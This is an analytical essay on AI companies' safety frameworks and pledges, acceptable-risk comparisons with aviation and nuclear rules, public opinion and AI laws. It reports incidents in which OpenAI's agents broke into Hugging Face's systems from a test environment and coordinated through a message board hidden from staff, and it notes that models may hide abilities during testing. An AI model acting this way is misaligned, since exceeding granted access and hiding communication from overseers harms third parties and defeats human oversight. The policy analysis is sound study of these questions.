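A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covered three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. OpenAI rated an ability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. It promised to have adequate safeguards before releasing a system with a High ability, and during development of a system with a Critical one.

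OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that the line soon drew criticism.

The full text, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, contains conditions that make the exception narrower than it sounds. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that a rival had released or developed such a system. It could then lower its own safeguards only if it:

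- judged that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledged the change
- kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shared information to prove it

The reasoning behind the clause works for some dangers but not for others. If a rival's chatbot will already help anyone make a biological weapon, a terrorist gains little when a second chatbot does the same. But an AI system that might escape control is a separate danger, whatever else is on the market. If two such systems each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the risk from both is:

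1 − 0.95² ≈ 9.8%, almost twice the risk from one.

A strict reading of the first condition would stop OpenAI from using the clause in the second case, but OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision, on the advice of an internal safety group. The third condition also sets a low minimum. If a rival's filters stop 60% of dangerous requests, filters that stop 61% are stronger.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the danger from models other companies have already released. OpenAI attached none of the three conditions to that judgement.

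OpenAI gave up nothing by writing the clause, and competition is the obvious explanation for it. But OpenAI also promised to announce publicly when it used the clause, which it probably wouldn't have done if it only wanted an excuse. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

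Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into levels, with stricter ones for more dangerous models. It also made a commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped that commitment.

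Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Futurism). The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of competition it expected.

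In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. The US government had become more interested in growth than in safety. And a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. RAND, a research institute, has called the highest level of protection against theft by the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

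| | Old policy | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training or release | No promise to pause |
| Models that could help make known kinds of biological or chemical weapons | Current safeguards | Current safeguards or better |
| Protecting future models from theft by states | Commitment by Anthropic | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that could automate AI research | Show that risks are acceptable | Pursue published goals, which are not binding |
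| Public reporting | Reports on particular models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |

The old promise was weaker than many people thought because, as Williams and Freund point out, a footnote contained an escape clause. At first the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Both the old and the new policy therefore depended on what rivals did, but the new one starts with looser requirements that Anthropic might tighten, instead of strict ones that it might loosen.

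If two companies are willing to match each other's safety standards but neither will move first, both will keep the standards they started with. They are equally willing to cooperate whether they start strict or loose, but the world is much safer if they start strict.

Version 3.0 did include promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead, for as long as the lead lasted. It would also delay if its precautions fell short of those of its competitors with such models, and it had strong evidence that all of them could show they had catastrophic risk under control. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, the situation in which much of the danger arises in race models. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of meeting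 the standard for controlling risk, all four would meet it only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. They doubted the company would ever have paused, and would rather it be honest about that. But they also think a report calling the risk unacceptable would not convince people of the danger if the company carried on, whereas a real pause would have. Other developers might also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

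In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

Competition explains this decision best. Anthropic gave this reason itself, and did not claim that AI had become less dangerous. Self-interest is hard to separate from competition, because by pausing the company would have lost money as well as its influence over safety. It kept the safeguards it could put in place "at reasonable costs" and dropped the commitment that could have become ruinous. But it doesn't abandon every principle that loses it money. Around the same time, it refused the Defense Department's terms and lost the business to OpenAI. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had published three more versions of its policy, according to its list of versions.

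### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement criticises Anthropic for warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

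Some signatories are safety researchers, while others want AI to develop faster. Although these groups are unlikely to agree about how dangerous AI is, both can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence about whether Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. Anthropic may also attract more criticism than its rivals because it has promised more.

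Anthropic still argues, as it did in February, that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would lead. It can also point to the model whose training it delayed to improve security. Someone who thinks its rivals would be much more reckless could accept this defence, but someone who thinks Anthropic makes those rivals hurry would not, even if every precaution it describes is real.

The statement came shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is weak evidence of the company's attitude, since companies have to tell investors about serious risks and can face lawsuits if they don't.

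### OpenAI pauses some of its training

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for anyone else. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company immediately stopped research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later let this work resume case by case, but some was still on hold in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

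It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on some of the models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while researchers did smaller ones to see how the models behaved. Axios thought this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model because of its hacking ability.

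OpenAI also slowed down because it was concerned that a coming model might have Critical hacking abilities, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* reports. Its 2025 framework required safeguards for such a model during development, before any release. The company's own rules may therefore have had some influence, although the break-in was embarrassing and could have led it to slow down without them.

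OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so the pause did not keep customers waiting long. In Gan's model, a month's lead multiplies a company's odds against one rival by about 1.08, so falling half a month behind would cut an even chance to about 49%. The real pause covered only some of OpenAI's work, but the delay to its largest run may have set the company back more, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much.

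OpenAI was cautious partly because its view of the danger had changed. Sam Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). But caution was also in OpenAI's own interest. A second break-in could have brought it lawsuits, new laws and the loss of business customers, whatever its rivals did.

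OpenAI's record before the break-in is less reassuring. According to Fortune (2026), its agents had worked together for months, leaving one another notes on a message board that employees did not know about. The head of Hugging Face called close tracking of agents' activity "101 of agent monitoring". Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If so, the company acted on its own staff's warnings only after an accident. OpenAI says its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as its models improved, and not simply a reaction.

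Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay could be a sacrifice, because public shareholders are a large source of money. But at the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so it was not giving up the means to keep growing.

### Proposals to slow down together

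Fudenberg and Koh note that when Dario Amodei called for pacing in September, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. A company gives up nothing by supporting a joint slowdown until one happens. The support could be sincere, since a company may well want to slow down if its rivals do too, but a company could equally voice support because it expects no agreement and wants to look responsible.

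Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

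Such limits need a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the words that actually come next in a passage of *n* words, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so an agreement could set a minimum perplexity that no model may go below until its developer proves that the model is safe.

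Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

These objections are serious. Developers usually train a model to predict text first, and then use reinforcement learning to make it good at long tasks such as programming. The later training can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models with reinforcement learning, which is the kind of training OpenAI paused in August. A developer could also cheat by training a model to predict the test passages badly.

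Companies can delay a limit by objecting to how it would be measured. Kaplan's decision to publish figures is some evidence against that motive here, because it gave rivals some information about Anthropic's models, and companies can match one another's pace only if they know roughly how far the others have got. But the proposal depends entirely on rivals agreeing, and neither company has slowed down because of it, so it is better evidence of the companies' preferences than of what they would give up.

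### The White House Accord

The companies have also made joint promises about safety. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

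1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

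OpenAI's trouble in July shows how the layers of oversight could help. The company had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads", and its staff missed the agents' message board. A good internal team or outside auditor might have noticed the gap, and a board committee could have insisted on closing it. But the accord would not have required OpenAI to train its models more slowly.

The accord is voluntary, with no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves room for later laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

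The accord required little sacrifice from the companies. Even if OpenAI spent $100 million a year on audits, that would be less than 0.01% of the valuation it was seeking. The accord also overlaps with what some signatories were already doing. Anthropic's February policy, for example, included regular risk reports to its board and a yearly outside check on whether the company had followed its own procedures. Because all six companies signed together, none risked falling behind the others by accepting the same audits.

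Self-interest explains the accord better than a new fear of AI does. The accord let the companies respond to an alarming series of break-ins without accepting rules that anyone could enforce. Axios reported Alex Bores's complaint that OpenAI had lobbied against audit proposals in Massachusetts and other states. If he is right, OpenAI opposed mandatory audits and then accepted voluntary ones. A company could have a decent reason for this, such as preferring one national standard to many local ones. But a voluntary audit is also much easier to drop when it becomes inconvenient.

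### Do limits protect the leaders?

Some critics are suspicious of the companies' interest in joint limits. Fudenberg and Koh mention warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their "rents", the extra profits from having too little competition.

A leading AI developer could profit from a rule that limits everyone's spending on training. Suppose it has revenue of $100 billion a year and spends $60 billion of that training new models, mainly because its rivals do the same. If a rule halves every company's training spending and sales stay the same, the developer's yearly profit rises from $40 billion to $70 billion. The rule also makes it harder for newcomers to overtake the company. It would gain even if AI were perfectly safe, so its support for joint limits is weak evidence that it fears a catastrophe. Slowing down while its rivals continue would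 be much stronger evidence, because that usually helps them.

How much a limit protects the leading companies depends on its design. If everyone has to advance at the same slow speed, the company in front stays in front. A ceiling on capability lets weaker companies catch up while the leader waits, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. But expensive safety requirements could keep small companies from passing the ceiling. Anthropic's policy recommends that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary paperwork, which would reduce this problem, though a small company with a very dangerous model should not be exempt.

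The companies' behaviour only partly fits the charge that they want rules in order to keep out competitors. If that was OpenAI's aim, it should have welcomed mandatory audits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Its reported lobbying suggests that it wanted fewer binding rules, or at least rules it could help to write. Even if the charge is true, limits may still be necessary, because a rule can enrich the leading companies and still prevent a disaster. A government could keep such a rule and tax the extra profits.

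The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would be a good test of motives, because they would stop the leading company first. If OpenAI reached a limit before its rivals, it would have to wait while they caught up.

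## How much risk is acceptable, and does the public have a say?

Some people who work on AI describe a risk thousands of times higher than the limits regulators set for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Most Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop until someone can check that their systems are safe. US state laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report accidents, and none of the main AI laws sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe.

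### Aircraft and reactors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aircraft, calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the plane. Under its guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. Engineers usually take this to mean a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so if a plane could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, as is traditionally assumed, the total risk could be up to one in 10 million per flight hour.

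The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a goal for people who live near a reactor. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, according to the NRC. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* puts the risk from all accidents at about 50 in 100,000 a year, so the goal is:

0.1% × 50/100,000 = 1 in 2 million a year

The goal is not itself a regulation, though it has influenced many of the NRC's decisions.

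Estimates of AI risk usually cover decades, so a fair comparison needs every figure in the same unit. If the risk is the same every year, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years becomes 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1% a year. The table converts the other figures the same way.

| Danger | Chance of killing a given person in a year | Multiple of the reactor goal |
|---|---|---|
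| Living near a reactor that just meets the goal | 0.00005% | 1 |
| Flying 20 hours a year in a plane that just meets the limit | 0.0002% | 4 |
| AI, superforecasters' median (0.38% by 2100) | 0.005% | About 100 |
| AI, surveyed researchers' median (5% within 100 years) | 0.05% | About 1,000 |
| AI, Hubinger (10% within ten years) | 1% | About 21,000 |

The researchers' figure also covers permanent loss of human power, so their estimate for deaths alone should be lower. Measured per hour, Hubinger's risk is only about 12 times the limit for a plane's systems. The yearly gap is much wider because a passenger spends only a few hours of the year in the air, while everyone is exposed to AI risk all year.

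Comparing the risk of extinction from AI with the risk of damage to a reactor's core makes AI look much safer than it should, because a core can be damaged without killing anyone. The NRC's goal for core damage is less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year (discussed in NRC, 2000). If all of the roughly 95 American reactors were at that limit, the chance of core damage somewhere in the country would be about 1% a year, the same as Hubinger's figure for extinction. But when a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, it caused no known deaths, because the building around it held in most of the radioactive material.

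### Does AI's lack of a failure record matter?

Developers can reply that aircraft and nuclear regulators have decades of failures to learn from, while nobody has a record of superhuman AI systems going wrong. If a regulator demanded proof that the risk was below 1 in 2 million, no developer could supply it.

Nuclear regulators once had the same problem. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* recounts that in 1956 engineers had too little experience with power reactors to calculate the probability of an accident. Regulators made pessimistic assumptions about what could go wrong, and required containment and isolation to protect the public if an accident happened. They had no method for calculating overall risk until 1975, and the NRC did not settle its safety goals until 1986.

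Aircraft designers also need more than a low calculated probability of failure. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to make sure the plane would survive. AI developers would find the same rule hard to meet. A developer that monitors a model by reading its chain of thought would have to show that the model could not do great harm even if that reasoning were false.

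The rule would also be harder to satisfy for AI than for mechanical parts. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a capable model may hide its abilities during testing. A broken valve can't deliberately hide its faults. Testers also have to run a model before they know whether running it is safe, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment.

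Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. The lack of a track record is a good reason not to demand a precise probability from them, but it doesn't justify accepting a larger danger. Early nuclear regulators, for example, responded to ignorance by adding safety margins.

### Growth against extinction

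People might reasonably accept more danger from AI than from a reactor if AI benefits them much more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much danger the benefits would justify. He first imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average consumption. If running the AI for a year carries a 1% risk of death, the cost of that risk is 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the AI is worth starting. As people get richer, they value a year of life at a higher multiple of their consumption, and society should stop when the multiple reaches ten, because the cost then equals the gain. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% from the beginning, and society should never start.

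When to stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ (gamma):

- If γ is 1, each doubling of income is worth as much as the last. Society should run the AI for 40 years, grow 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction.
- If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last. Society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%.

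In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With it, consumption grows at 10% or becomes infinite immediately, and AI may also double the length of life. These are the largest chances of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
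|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Even infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk, partly because it would add little to the value of life. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. A year is therefore worth 6 now and would be worth 7 with infinite consumption. For that gain, people should accept at most a 1 − 6/7, or 14%, chance of death. But ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same gain without the gamble, which halves the figure to about 7%.

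Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose value in this way. A second century of life is worth about as much as the first. If γ is 2 or 3, a doubled lifespan would make a 10% chance of extinction acceptable, but no amount of wealth would. Developers who want to defend a risk of that size therefore need to base their case on medical benefits, as Dario Amodei often does, rather than on economic growth.

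Even then, Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Waiting could be better than either if ten years of safety research could cut the risk and people still got the cures afterwards. Jones acknowledges this, and says his risk figures are invented.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people disagree. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed giving extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, with a coefficient of 1.2. If the coefficient is used as an exponent, 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000.

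The results also depend heavily on how much weight future people receive. When Jones discounts the future less, with γ at 3 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if lives stay the same length, but rises from 27% to 91% if they double. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses the same kind of formula and warns that applying it to extinction is largely unexplored. A government could not safely take an acceptable risk from such a table, but it can use the model to see which assumptions a large gamble depends on.

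One of Jones's findings does not fit well with the large risks that the billionaires running AI companies accept. Poorer people gain more from extra income, so they should be more willing than rich people to take risks. By that reasoning, these billionaires should be among the most cautious people. Their behavior is easier to explain by the reward for winning the competition, which Jones leaves out.

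### Staking other people's lives

Häggström asks you to imagine riding in a taxi with two family members as it approaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing all three of you. You would refuse. Unlike the driver, the heads of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

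Jones asks whether a gamble is good for people on average. The consent objection is about who may decide to take the gamble, so it applies even if, by Jones's figures, the gamble is worth taking. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would probably help.

Häggström accepts that medical consent doesn't transfer easily to whole societies. If everyone on Earth had a veto, one person could stop any large project. He therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. People who die waiting for a cure never consented to the delay, as a supporter of fast development could point out. But a delay, unlike extinction, still lets people choose to build the technology later. American elections could provide only part of the collective consent, since about 4% of the world's people live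 in the United States.

To consent collectively, people would need some agreement on how much risk is tolerable. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own is 2%, and he argues that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%.

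### What the public would accept

The most direct survey evidence on tolerable risk comes from Noetel's Australian study, in which half of respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe for benefits that included 20 more years of life. Jones's approach would permit far more risk. In his simplest example, which does not discount the future, raising life expectancy from 80 to 100 years would justify a risk of up to 1 − 80/100, or 20%. Respondents may have refused because they thought extinction much worse than the sum of individual deaths, doubted that they would get the benefits, or disliked the idea of gambling with lives.

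In the same survey, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, and 80% would support a ten-year delay to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that delay is easy to defend, even on the generous assumption that advanced AI would save 30 million lives a year. Ten years without it would then mean 300 million more deaths, or 3.7% of everyone alive, but the lower risk would save an expected 4.5%. A majority also supported delays of 50 years. On the same assumption, those would lead to more deaths than they prevented, unless one also counts future generations.

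Pollsters have mostly asked Americans about the pace of AI development. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll that offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose stopping work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose slowing down. In the same poll, 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down, and 9% were opposed.

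Support for stopping depends on the alternatives a poll offers. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, but the gap between 64% and 30% need not come from bias. Many people who would accept a pause may prefer a slowdown when a pollster offers one. Few people in these polls want developers to go faster.

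The public also cares more about keeping control of AI than about beating China. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. People could call both important, so a forced choice is a better test. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The appeal of the word "careful" probably contributed to that 60-point gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

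### Which laws restrain developers?

Most American state laws on frontier AI require developers to disclose what they are doing but don't limit what they do.

| Law | What it requires or allows | Restraint on developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Mostly disclosure, though developers must follow their own frameworks |
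| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Mostly disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | Disclosure and an outside check |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines | Binding |

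Disclosure can still change behaviour. A company that has to report a break-out within 72 hours has a reason to prevent one, and California can penalise a developer that breaks its published promises. But the developer writes those promises and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, which is about ten minutes' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

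The Illinois audits come closest to the independent standards that 86% of Americans want. The law firm Morrison Foerster says they are the first that any state has required. An auditor can find that a company has ignored its own rules, but an audit alone does not make weak rules stronger.

The European Commission has much more power. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion. It can also keep a model off the European market, and an American developer would then lose customers even if no American law applied. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within weeks, after their agents' break-ins. The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the law exempts research, including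 tests like those in which the break-ins happened. If they are right, the Commission's powers would begin only after that stage.

### Elections, lobbying and China

The midterm elections in November 2026 were the first national vote after the September warnings, but they gave voters no obvious way to slow AI down. In Labow's poll shortly before the vote, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it. A party could lose votes over such widespread dissatisfaction if another party offered a clear alternative. AI also ranked low among voters' concerns, which further weakened the pressure on the parties. The data centres that power AI did become prominent in some major races, but opposition to a local data centre doesn't show that a voter is worried about extinction.

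Lobbying is most effective when voters aren't watching. A legislator who weakens an audit requirement may slightly annoy 86% of the public, but most of them will never hear about it, while the affected companies will certainly notice. Still, the companies don't always get their way. Illinois passed an audit requirement despite the kind of lobbying Alex Bores complains about.

The federal government has so far preferred the voluntary White House Accord to enforceable limits. Trump resists a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and has said the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". In June 2026, 54% of Republicans considered it important for the country to lead in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats (Pew Research Center, 2026).

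Yet in September, 54% of Republicans also told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. A joint slowdown with China could satisfy both wishes, since neither country would fall behind. But in May, Fox News (2026) found that six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to regulate AI independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries.
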